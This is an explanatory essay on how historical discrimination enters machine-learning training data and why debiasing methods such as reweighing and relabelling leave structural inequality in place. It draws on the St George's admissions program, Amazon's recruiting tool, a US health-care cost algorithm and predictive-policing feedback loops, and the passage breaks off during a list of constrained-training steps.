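# Inherited bias from historical training data, and why debiasing techniques alone do not fix structurally unequal outcomes

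## The argument and the terms it depends on

In machine learning, historical bias is bias that a model learns from data recording a society or institution that discriminated, even if the data were collected well. It matters most where organisations use models to make decisions about people. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists lending, hiring and online advertising as fields where this is already common, and pretrial detention, child maltreatment screening and welfare eligibility among those where it is growing. Researchers have responded by developing debiasing techniques, which change a model's data, training or outputs to make a chosen statistic more nearly equal across groups. Critics argue that outcomes remain unequal after debiasing because much of the inequality has causes outside the model. They think the teams that audit such systems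 need social and historical knowledge, diverse members and the power to require a remedy.

### The program at St George's

An early case began in the 1970s, before most of the technology existed. Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its admissions assessors, started writing a program to do the first screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to imitate them, and by 1979 had a program that agreed with the selection panel's gradings 90 to 95 per cent of the time. From 1982 it did all the initial selection. About three quarters of applicants were rejected at that stage, and roughly 70 per cent of those who got an interview received an offer.

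The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three on average. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reported that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program reproduced the selectors' existing bias and added none of its own.

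Comparing medical schools' intakes would not have exposed any of this. About 12 per cent of St George's students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better than most. Lowry and Macpherson pointed out that such percentages mean little without data on who applied, which nobody could get at the time.

The discovery came partly by chance. Collier (2020) recounts it in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* as a senior lecturer at the school who had worked on discrimination for years. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, warned his manager that the program discriminated, and the manager told him to keep the matter confidential so that Collier would not hear of it. A committee had also looked at the program (accounts differ on when) and left it in place. According to IEEE Spectrum, the committee's members noticed that the program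 gave weight to name and birthplace, and Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and made only a marginal difference.

In November 1986 Collier saw Evans processing forms. He asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the man would get an interview and the woman would not. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the 15 and three points that IEEE Spectrum reports. The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the report came out on 25 February 1988, and that the school had accepted the allegations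 as proven and revised its procedures.

### From records to decisions

Franglen adjusted his rules by hand until their output matched the panel's. Machine learning automates this adjustment. It starts from a file of past cases. Each case has some inputs, which are the facts about the person that the model may use, and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. At St George's, the inputs came from the application form and the label was the panel's grading. A training procedure gives each input a starting weight, then repeatedly compares the resulting predictions with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch.

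A new applicant has inputs x but no label Y yet, so the model computes a score s(x), often an estimate of the probability of the outcome, P(Y = 1 | X = x). The usual way to turn scores into decisions, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes, is to fix a threshold t and act on everyone whose score is at least t.

This procedure does not depend on the labels being just, or even on their measuring what the organisation cares about. The label at St George's recorded whether the panel graded an applicant well, not whether the applicant would make a good doctor. The 90 to 95 per cent agreement therefore measured only how closely the results matched the panel's grading.

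### Measuring the difference between groups

Most arguments about fair models come down to which fraction one computes. Suppose that a city uses a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and that the label is "investigation found an error". Suppose too that the city, for once, investigates everybody, so that it also knows the truth about the claims the model passed over. (Usually it would not. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same gap in pretrial data, where nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.)

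| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, error found | 12 | 12 |
| Flagged, no error | 12 | 12 |
| Not flagged, error found | 8 | 28 |
| Not flagged, no error | 68 | 48 |
| Everyone | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the recorded outcome, here 20 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B.

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, means that the model selects or flags each group at the same rate. It holds in this table because the model flags 24 out of every 100 people in each group.

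The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. It is 60 per cent in group A (12 of 20) and 30 per cent in group B (12 of 40). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. It is 15 per cent in group A (12 of 80) and 20 per cent in group B (12 of 60). Equalised odds requires both rates to be equal across groups, which this model does not achieve for either rate.

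The false positive share counts the same wrongly flagged people as a percentage of everyone in the group, and here it is 12 per cent for both groups. An official could therefore truthfully say that wrongful investigations fall equally on the two groups, even though an honest claimant in group B runs a higher risk of one.

Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. The flag works as a score with two values, high and low. A high score means a 50 per cent chance of an error in either group. A low score means a chance of about 11 per cent in group A (8 of 76) and about 37 per cent in group B (28 of 76), so the model is not calibrated.

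The same model therefore passes two of these tests and fails the others, and when base rates differ, no model can pass them all except in special cases. Which failures are harmful also depends on the decision. In this city, a false positive means that an honest person is investigated, whereas at St George's it would have meant an interview for someone the panel would have rejected.

### What the law counts as discrimination

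Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, defines disparate treatment as treating otherwise similar people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. British law calls this direct discrimination. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, arises when a seemingly neutral rule puts one protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. The workbook's example is a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers, which disadvantages applicants of other nationalities however fluent they are.

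Suppose an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants. If it deducts points from the women because of their sex, that is disparate treatment. Suppose instead that it requires everyone to have five years of unbroken employment, which 50 of the men and 35 of the women have. The rule never mentions sex, but the women's selection rate is 70 per cent of the men's (35/50). Guidance that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 treats a rate below four fifths of the most selected group's as evidence of adverse impact, so 35 women would be too few and 40 would be just enough. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. A gap can arise by chance when the numbers are small, and an employer may still defend its requirement as necessary for the job. Whether and how far the law should cover disparate impact is now disputed in the United States.

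The rule compares selection rates and ignores labels, which makes it a relaxed form of statistical parity. Applying it requires knowing each applicant's group, and here the two doctrines conflict. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) notes an apparent tension between considering group membership explicitly and intervening to avoid discrimination. The Commission faced this problem in practice in 1988, when it recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national application form. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minority applicants should require identifying them, which the program had already been doing for years.

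Deducting points for a surname is plainly disparate treatment, so in that respect St George's is an easy case. Anyone who read the rules could have found the two weights and deleted them. Researchers disagree mostly about cases that have no such weight.

### The argument in four premises

The critics' case runs as follows.

1. Records of past decisions carry past discrimination.
2. Debiasing equalises chosen statistics of a model, measured against those records.
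3. People's outcomes also depend on conditions that the model does not change.
4. Finding and repairing the harm therefore takes knowledge, members and authority that a statistical test lacks.

The first premise covers two different faults. Mitchell and colleagues separate statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, where the data may be perfectly accurate but the world they describe is objectionable. Arrest records can be a poor measure of crime because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, a measurement error that better data would reduce. But even a perfect measure of crime would, on their account, reflect societal bias, including in how a society defines crime. They write that societal bias may have no technical solution.

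The second premise can be tested by using the St George's panel's gradings as labels. An applicant whom the panel marked down for her surname is then recorded as a correct rejection. A program that reproduced every grading exactly would have a true positive rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it would satisfy equalised odds perfectly while discriminating just as much as the panel did. Statistical parity avoids this problem because its formula does not include the label, and a comparison of interview rates might well have exposed the school if anyone had held the figures. The premise is therefore true of error rates and calibration but needs qualifying for statistical parity. Parity has a different limitation, because a gap in selection rates does not show whether the selectors caused it or something earlier did.

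The third premise concerns structural inequality, meaning lasting differences in opportunity that many institutions and rules produce together, even if no decision-maker today is prejudiced. For example, a court can use a model to predict which defendants will miss a hearing, and engineers can equalise its errors across racial groups. Some defendants will still miss the hearing because they have no transport or childcare, and Barocas and colleagues suggest that providing these may be the better intervention. Fairness measures assess how an institution distributes the decisions available to it, but Mitchell and colleagues observe that they do not assess whether any of those decisions is acceptable.

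The St George's case gives the fourth premise some support. Collier and Burke had recently published an article accusing other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection, and Collier had already written to the dean several times about a handwritten score on application forms, so he was prepared to recognize the bias. Evans had known for two years but could do nothing, while the Commission had legal powers. Yet the decisive evidence came from a crude technical test that changed two fields and held everything else fixed. The Commission's powers also led to little redress. Sixty lost interviews a year would add up to as many as 240 over the four years that Collier gives for the program's use. The Commission chose not to serve the formal notice that the law allowed, and the school, after trying to contact people who might have suffered, had offered places to three.

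The fourth premise also does not follow from the first three, despite its "therefore." If the first three are true, a statistical test misses something, but it does not follow that an audit team with diverse members and a knowledge of history would catch it, or that legal powers would fix it. Those claims need their own evidence about audits and institutions.

The word "alone" limits the thesis to the claim that debiasing is not enough where the inequality is structural, even if it reduces harm, sometimes by a lot. Some critics go further. Davis, Williams and Yang write in *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021) that computational correctives "invariably fall short", and Davis and Williams, in their 2026 book *The Injustice of Fairness*, want the field to aim for repair and redress instead of fairness. A single well-documented case in which a technical correction worked would count against "invariably".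 Refuting the weaker thesis would take an equally well-documented case of structural inequality in which the correction closed the gap in people's outcomes while the institutions around the model stayed the same.

Barocas and colleagues accept most of the structural criticism but still argue for working on the decision itself. Someone claiming discrimination can name a particular firm or school and ask for a change it is able to make, and some of these changes are more feasible than reforming housing or education. The St George's case partly supports this argument. Many people had long suspected that British medical schools discriminated, and the Commission could prove it against St George's partly because Franglen had written the selectors' preferences down as numbers.

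## How past discrimination enters training data

At St George's, the panel's prejudice entered the program directly because Franglen treated the panel's gradings as the right answers. Discrimination can also enter training data when developers choose a label that measures the wrong thing, when an organisation has watched some people more closely than others, or when the remaining inputs reveal people's race or sex after someone has deleted those fields. A fix that works in one of these cases can have no effect in another.

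### Historical bias and missing data

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) called historical bias "preexisting bias" because it has roots in social institutions, practices and attitudes that exist before anyone builds the system. The paper distinguished it from technical bias, which comes from limits in the design, and from emergent bias, which appears once people use the system in changing circumstances. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) applied similar reasoning to data mining. It argued that an algorithm can inherit the prejudice of earlier decision-makers, pick up the biases of society at large, or find a useful regularity that is really an old pattern of exclusion.

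Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use "historical bias" more narrowly, to mean bias that remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the world itself is the problem. In 2018, women made up 5 per cent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 95 men in every 100 pictures would be accurate, but people could still reasonably object to it. Suresh and Guttag classify prejudiced ratings and poorly chosen labels separately, as measurement bias. The broader sense of historical bias includes both, because in both cases the data record discrimination by a society or institution.

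Unrepresentative sampling is a separate problem from past discrimination. About 45 per cent of the 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on some categories, such as "bridegroom", when the pictures came from Pakistan or India. Adding pictures from those countries is an obvious remedy.

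They illustrate the difference with two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague trains a model on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, and it rarely predicts that a woman is suitable. He also collects many more women's records, but his model does not change.

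Suppose assessors approve 80 per cent of suitable men and 50 per cent of suitable women. A file with 100 suitable women will contain about 50 approvals, and a file with 10,000 will contain about 5,000. The larger file gives a more precise estimate of the assessors' approval rate for suitable women, but it does not show what that rate should be.

Suresh and Guttag express this in symbols. X and Y are the true characteristics and the true outcome that a developer wants. A sampling step, s, determines who enters the file. One measurement step, r, then turns X into the recorded inputs, and another, t, turns Y into the recorded label. The smile detector had a fault in s, but the hiring file had a fault in t, so every additional woman's record was labeled by the same faulty step.

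Testing the model on held-out records from the same file would not reveal the fault either, because the same assessors labeled them.

Discrimination can also make training data unrepresentative. Barocas and Selbst told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) that an employer's records may contain few members of a protected group because the employer has turned them away. More data would help, but the employer may have no more to collect. Sampling in proportion to the population does not fully solve the problem, because a small group still supplies few examples. A model may then predict the majority's behaviour more accurately than the minority's, as Barocas, Bradley and colleagues note in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (2017).

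### Past judgments used as labels

When a label records someone's judgment, a model is trained as if that judgment were fact. Barocas and Selbst gave the example of an employer that has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model trained on those decisions can learn to reject such applicants too. A model trained on performance reviews can also learn to underrate disabled employees if managers have given them lower marks for equally good work.

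Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a famous example, although the evidence about it is incomplete. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on the accounts of five anonymous people familiar with the project. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. Amazon's team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models learned from CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly from men.

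By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruiting tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", for instance in the name of a chess club, and CVs of people who had studied at either of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in some other way. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

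Biased labels are a plausible explanation for the penalties, but this is not established because Dastin does not report which outcome the models predicted. If the label was a past hiring decision, the models probably copied recruiters' preferences, much as Franglen's program copied the panel's. If the models rated CVs by their resemblance to those Amazon usually received, the shortage of women could have produced the same penalties even if no recruiter had undervalued a woman.

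Besides its sex bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources said that it was returning almost random results when Amazon shut the project down. It is unclear whether any applicant lost a job because of the tool. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the results. St George's is the better-documented case of biased labels.

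Barocas and Selbst wrote in 2014 that when past intentional discrimination has shaped the data, there is often no obvious way to adjust them. To correct the labels for applicants it rejected, an employer would need to know how well they would have done the job, but it has no record of their performance because it never hired them.

### Medical costs used as a label for illness

Sometimes a developer cannot record the outcome that matters and trains the model on a substitute, called a proxy label. A proxy label can mislead even when every entry is correct and nobody was judged unfairly in making it.

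*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a system of this kind. US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many of these organisations use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. The researchers had unusually good access to one widely used algorithm, obtaining its inputs, label and scores at a large academic hospital, along with patients' later health records. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

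The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

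Yet the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later incurred costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The algorithm was roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness. An examiner who checked its predictions only against cost, the label it was trained on, would have found little wrong.

The gap between cost and illness came from differences in the care that patients received. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes from earlier research: poorer patients have more trouble with transport, work and childcare, some doctors treat Black patients differently, and many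 Black patients trust the health system less. Because the label was cost, the combined effect of these causes appeared in the data as lower need.

Cost was an understandable choice of label, because the programme aimed partly to save money and sicker patients cost more on average. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how accurately they predicted costs.

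To see how the choice of label affected the results, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. None used race. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the total-cost label and 26.7 per cent under the chronic-conditions label. The chronic-conditions model was less effective at identifying the patients with the highest spending, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent under the total-cost label.

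The study's best-known figure measures how large the disparity was. The researchers took the original algorithm's ranking and replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Changing the label produced a smaller increase.

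Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have made that share 18.3 per cent. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

The repair also worked outside the hospital. The Chicago Booth business-school article *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than 80 per cent. *Research Insights*, from the US health-care research foundation NIHCM, defines this bias as the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared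 with White patients who had the same score.

This is strong evidence against the claim by Davis, Williams and Yang that computational correctives "invariably fall short", at least when the problem is the label. The fix worked because the hospital already had another measure of need. Once someone has thought of alternative labels and recorded them, choosing between them may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could pick the least biased label using 1,024 patients, or 3 per cent of the data, in a health-care claims dataset with the same three kinds of label.

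The new label, a count of diagnosed conditions, is also a proxy. Suresh and Guttag point out that a diagnosis is an imperfect record of a disease, because doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups. If Black patients see specialists less often, the count may still understate their needs. The results also cover only which patients the algorithm would select, so they do not show how much healthier those patients became. The new label did not change the unequal care that had made cost a poor label.

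### Records that depend on where someone looked

Organisations often record an outcome only where they have looked for it. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a factory where supervisors watch one group of workers more closely than the others. The supervisors will find more mistakes in that group, and may then decide to watch it even more closely.

An organisation's actions can distort its records even without prejudice. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending patients with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who had needed further care.

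Predictive policing uses past records to decide where to send patrols. Lum and Isaac examined it in 2016, and Ensign and colleagues analysed the feedback that arises when those patrols produce new records, which then guide later patrols, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

A hypothetical city has two districts, North and South, each with the same population and 500 offences a week. Police have 1,000 patrol hours a week and record one offence for every five hours, wherever they patrol. For historical reasons, North starts with 600 hours and South with 400. Police therefore record 120 offences in North and 80 in South, although the true numbers are the same. Each month the city uses the latest records to reallocate patrols. The table shows North's weekly patrol hours under three rules.

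| Month | Hours follow each district's share of police records | 100 hours move to the district with more police records | Hours follow each district's share of police records and residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 700 | 550 |
| 3 | 600 | 800 | 525 |
| 4 | 600 | 900 | 513 |

Under the proportional rule, North has 60 per cent of the records, so it keeps 60 per cent of the patrols. The original imbalance stays the same, and each month's records appear to justify it. Under the rule that moves 100 hours at a time, the imbalance grows quickly. By the fourth month police record 180 offences in North and 20 in South, and an official who looked only at those figures would conclude that North had nine times as much crime.

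The last column adds 100 offences a week that residents of each district report themselves. North then has 220 of the 400 records in the first month, or 55 per cent, so its share of patrols starts to fall towards half. Records that do not depend on patrols can weaken the loop, but only if residents of both districts are equally willing to call the police. Under the other rule, residents' reports would not stop the loop, because North would still have more records and gain 100 hours.

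The example shows that the loop can happen, but not how far it has gone in any real city. It assumes equal offending, and police records alone could not confirm this. It also shows why more data may not help. Four months of these records are no better than one month as evidence of where crime occurs, and under the second rule they are worse.

Arrest records can introduce the same distortion into other systems. COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, takes into account a defendant's earlier arrests and those of friends and family. Suresh and Guttag note that police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily. A defendant from one of these neighbourhoods can therefore have a longer record than someone who did the same things elsewhere.

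### Inputs that reveal race or sex

Deleting race or sex from a dataset often leaves much of the same information in other inputs. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls this "redundant encodings." The best-known example is home address, which can reveal race where housing is segregated. Franglen's program used surname and place of birth in this way.

A training procedure can do the same without anyone intending it. Suppose a panel assesses 500 women and 500 men who are equally qualified, and approves 40 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men. Eighty per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men list a certain hobby, which the panel ignores. A developer then deletes sex from the file and trains a model with the hobby as its only input.

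| | Women approved | Men approved | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the hobby | 160 of 400 | 30 of 50 | 190 of 450 (42%) |
| Does not list it | 40 of 100 | 270 of 450 | 310 of 550 (56%) |

The hobby predicts approval because most people who list it are women, even though it has nothing to do with the job or with the panel's decisions about any individual woman or man. The model gives people who list the hobby a score of 42 per cent and everyone else 56 per cent. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 50 per cent, it will interview 20 per cent of the women and 90 per cent of the men.

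That gap is far wider than the panel's, because the threshold turns a modest difference in scores into a yes or a no. Removing sex from the inputs helped slightly. A model given each applicant's sex would have scored every woman at 40 per cent and every man at 60, and the employer would have interviewed all the men and none of the women. Real models have many inputs, so their results are usually less extreme. But additional inputs can also make it easier to tell women from men, which is why Amazon's engineers could not be confident that neutralising a few words was enough.

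In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) tests a model for unequal treatment by training a second model to predict people's protected group from how much each input contributed to their scores. If its predictions are better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently, even if their selection rates are equal. A model might raise women's scores on one input and lower them on another, so that the two effects cancel out in the totals.

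Barocas and Selbst told the commissioners that Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon leave, found that distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Evolv removed this input because it knew that distance could also be closely related to race, due to residential segregation, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be before it is worrying, or how relevant an input must be to justify using it anyway.

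An input can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the real target worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients the health-care programme identifies. If patients who live far from a clinic receive less care, for example, adding distance would help a model predict their low costs, but would push them further down a list meant to rank people by illness. The cost and chronic-conditions models selected very different groups even though both excluded race, so leaving out race neither caused the programme's bias nor cured it.

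### False records and true records of unequal treatment

Unlike the hobby, which predicted only the panel's prejudice, Evolv's distance measure did predict who would leave. Barocas and Selbst describe models that rely on such inputs as "too good", because their accuracy exposes how unevenly society has distributed the qualities that employers want.

Historical bias therefore includes both false records of people and true records of people whom society has treated unequally. A record is false when a panel marks a good applicant as a poor one, or when a district's file shows more crime because police spent more time there. Mitchell and colleagues draw a similar distinction between statistical and societal bias, but whether a record is false depends on the question someone uses it to answer. The hospital's cost figures were accurate about spending but were a false record of illness. A false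 record can, at least in principle, be replaced with a better measurement, and in the hospital's case one already existed.

Mortgage lending in the United States has produced both kinds. Redlining is the practice of refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there. From the 1930s, federal agencies and private lenders denied mortgages or mortgage insurance in many Black neighbourhoods, until Congress outlawed the practice in the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Ferrara mentions a credit model that refuses loans to creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining. Such data are a false record, since the applicants would have repaid. A model could learn this error if a lender had recorded old refusals as evidence of bad risk.

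Inherited wealth is harder to deal with. Families that redlining kept from buying a house missed the rise in house prices and had less to leave to their children. Suppose a lender today has 1,000 borrowers whose families could buy and 1,000 whose families could not because of redlining. All have the same income and loan size, and 100 people in each group lose their jobs during the year. Of those 100, 80 in the first group have enough family money to keep paying, but only 40 in the second do. The lender therefore records missed payments by 2 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second.

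Every entry in that file is correct. Data on more borrowers would make the same percentages more precise, and no better label exists, because missed payments are what the lender wants to predict. A perfectly accurate model would rate the second group as riskier on average, and whether the lender would wrong them by acting on that rating is a moral question. If the file also contains old refusals by prejudiced loan officers, removing those refusals would correct the false part of the record but would not change the difference in family savings.

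## What debiasing techniques do

The health-care algorithm improved because researchers found a better label in the hospital's own records. Often no better label exists, and developers must work with the data they have. They can change the data before training, add a fairness constraint during training, or adjust a finished model's decisions. All three methods require a record of each person's group and target a statistic that someone has chosen beforehand.

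### Reweighing the training data

Kamiran and Calders proposed a method in 2012 that leaves every entry in the file as it is and changes only how much each record counts. They named it reweighing, though many authors write "reweighting". As Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set it out, a record from group g with label l receives the weight

w(g, l) = P(g) × P(l) / P(g, l)

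The numerator is the share of records that would have both this group and this label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually have both.

Suppose a dataset has 100 past job applications, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and 50 of the 100 are labeled positive. If group and label were unrelated, 30 of group A's 60 applications would be positive. In fact 40 are, so each of those 40 gets a weight of 30/40, or 0.75.

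| Records | Number in the file | Number if group and label were unrelated | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Group A, negative | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, positive | 10 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Group B, negative | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 20 |

The weighting changes the share of positive labels from two thirds in group A and a quarter in group B to half in each group. The training procedure multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the record's weight, so a mistake on one of group B's ten positive records is penalized three times as heavily as a mistake on one of its negative records. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of reference sheets on debiasing methods, adds that the training procedure must be able to use weights.

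The method assumes, as *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) explains, that predictions will probably be unrelated to group if the training labels are unrelated to group and the predictions stay reasonably close to those labels.

Reweighing changes the association between group and label in the data, but it does not correct any labels or change anyone's circumstances. The ten successful applicants from group B are now counted as twenty. If prejudiced managers wrongly turned down 15 others from the group, those 15 keep their negative labels, and each counts as two thirds of a record.

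Even so, the method can undo the effect of a prejudiced panel. In the earlier hobby example, a panel approved 40 per cent of women and 60 per cent of equally qualified men, and a model without access to sex used a hobby as a stand-in for it. Reweighing gives approved women and rejected men a weight of 1.25, and rejected women and approved men a weight of 0.83. The weighted approval rate is then exactly 50 per cent both for people who list the hobby and for people who do not. The hobby no longer predicts approval, so the model cannot use it to disadvantage women.

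The reweighing formula does not distinguish false records from true ones, so it also changes the rates in the lender's file from the same section, where every label was true. In that file, 2 per cent of one group and 6 per cent of the other missed payments, because redlining had left the second group's families with less money to fall back on. After reweighing, the rate is 4 per cent in both. A model that could tell the groups apart would then overstate the first group's risk and understate the second's, and 60 borrowers in the second group would still miss payments.

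### When reweighing harms a small group

Amsterdam has used reweighing on a model for welfare investigations, so it matters whom reweighing harms when the labels are accurate. Ionescu and colleagues tested this on simulated people. In each of 3,000 repetitions, they generated 10,000 people per condition. An event, such as an illness, happened to 10 per cent of group B and, depending on the condition, to roughly 7, 10 or 13.5 per cent of group A. Group A made up either a fifth or half of the population. The researchers trained models with and without reweighing and measured the share of true cases that each model missed.

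Reweighing worked as intended where group A was small and had the lower base rate. It narrowed the gap between the groups' miss rates from 15.8 to 2.6 percentage points, mostly because the model missed far fewer of the small group's cases. But it also raised the large group's miss rate by 2 points.

The result was much worse where the small group had the higher base rate. Its miss rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The gap between the groups still narrowed, from 10.3 to 2.1 points, so anyone who looked only at the gap would have reported an improvement. About three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more people in the small group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking it would not have exposed the problem.

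Reweighing pulls each group's predictions towards the average for the whole population, which depends mostly on the larger group. Take a case where the outcome rate is 13.5 per cent in a small group, 10 per cent in a large one and 10.7 per cent overall. In a logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, reweighing multiplies the odds for everyone in the small group by about 0.77. Someone with a predicted probability of 55 per cent drops to about 48, so a model that flags people at 50 per cent no longer flags them. The large group's predictions barely change because its rate is already close to the average.

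Reweighing harmed the small group in all six kinds of model that Ionescu and colleagues tried, raising its miss rate by 3.9 to 6.2 points. One of them, a decision tree, had almost no gap between the groups until reweighing created one of 4.3 points.

These simulations assume accurate labels and give the models each person's group as an input, which many real systems leave out. Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to show how much the labels matter. Doctors screen mothers from ethnic minorities for it less often, so the records may undercount their cases. If so, raising their predicted risk may correct an error. But if the records were accurate and these mothers' true rate were higher, the same method would leave more of them without help. It is impossible to tell from the data alone which is the case.

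### Changing labels and dropping old records

Kamiran and Calders also proposed relabelling. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. The developer trains an ordinary model, finds the records closest to its dividing line between yes and no, and flips their labels until the groups' rates match. In the file of 100 applications, the developer would change ten of group A's positive labels to negative and ten of group B's negative labels to positive. The new labels may be no more accurate than the old ones, since closeness to the line is not evidence that a manager made a mistake. In the paper's tests, another method often beat relabelling on accuracy and disparity together.

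Dropping old records is cruder but sometimes right. If a lender's loan officers followed a discriminatory policy until a known date, deleting their decisions from before that date removes false labels that reweighing would keep. It also shrinks the sample. Suppose the lender has 10,000 records from ten years, of which 300 concern a small group, and it keeps only the last two years. About 60 of the small group's records remain. The margin of error on a rate near 50 per cent grows from about 6 percentage points to about 13 for that group, and from 1 point to about 2 for everyone else. Deletion therefore reduces accuracy most for the group it should help, unless that group has become much more common in recent records.

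It also helps only if the newer records are better. At St George's they were not, because the program applied the same deductions every year from 1982. In the lender's case, recent records would still show the effect of unequal family wealth.

### Constraining the training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Constrained training looks for the model with the fewest errors among those that keep a chosen gap below a limit, ε. For statistical parity, the problem is

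minimise P(h(X) ≠ Y), subject to |P(h(X) = 1 | group g) − P(h(X) = 1)| ≤ ε for every group g

where h(X) is the model's decision. Agarwal and colleagues solve this by attaching a price to the gap:

1. Train an ordinary model and measure how far each group's selection rate is from the overall rate.
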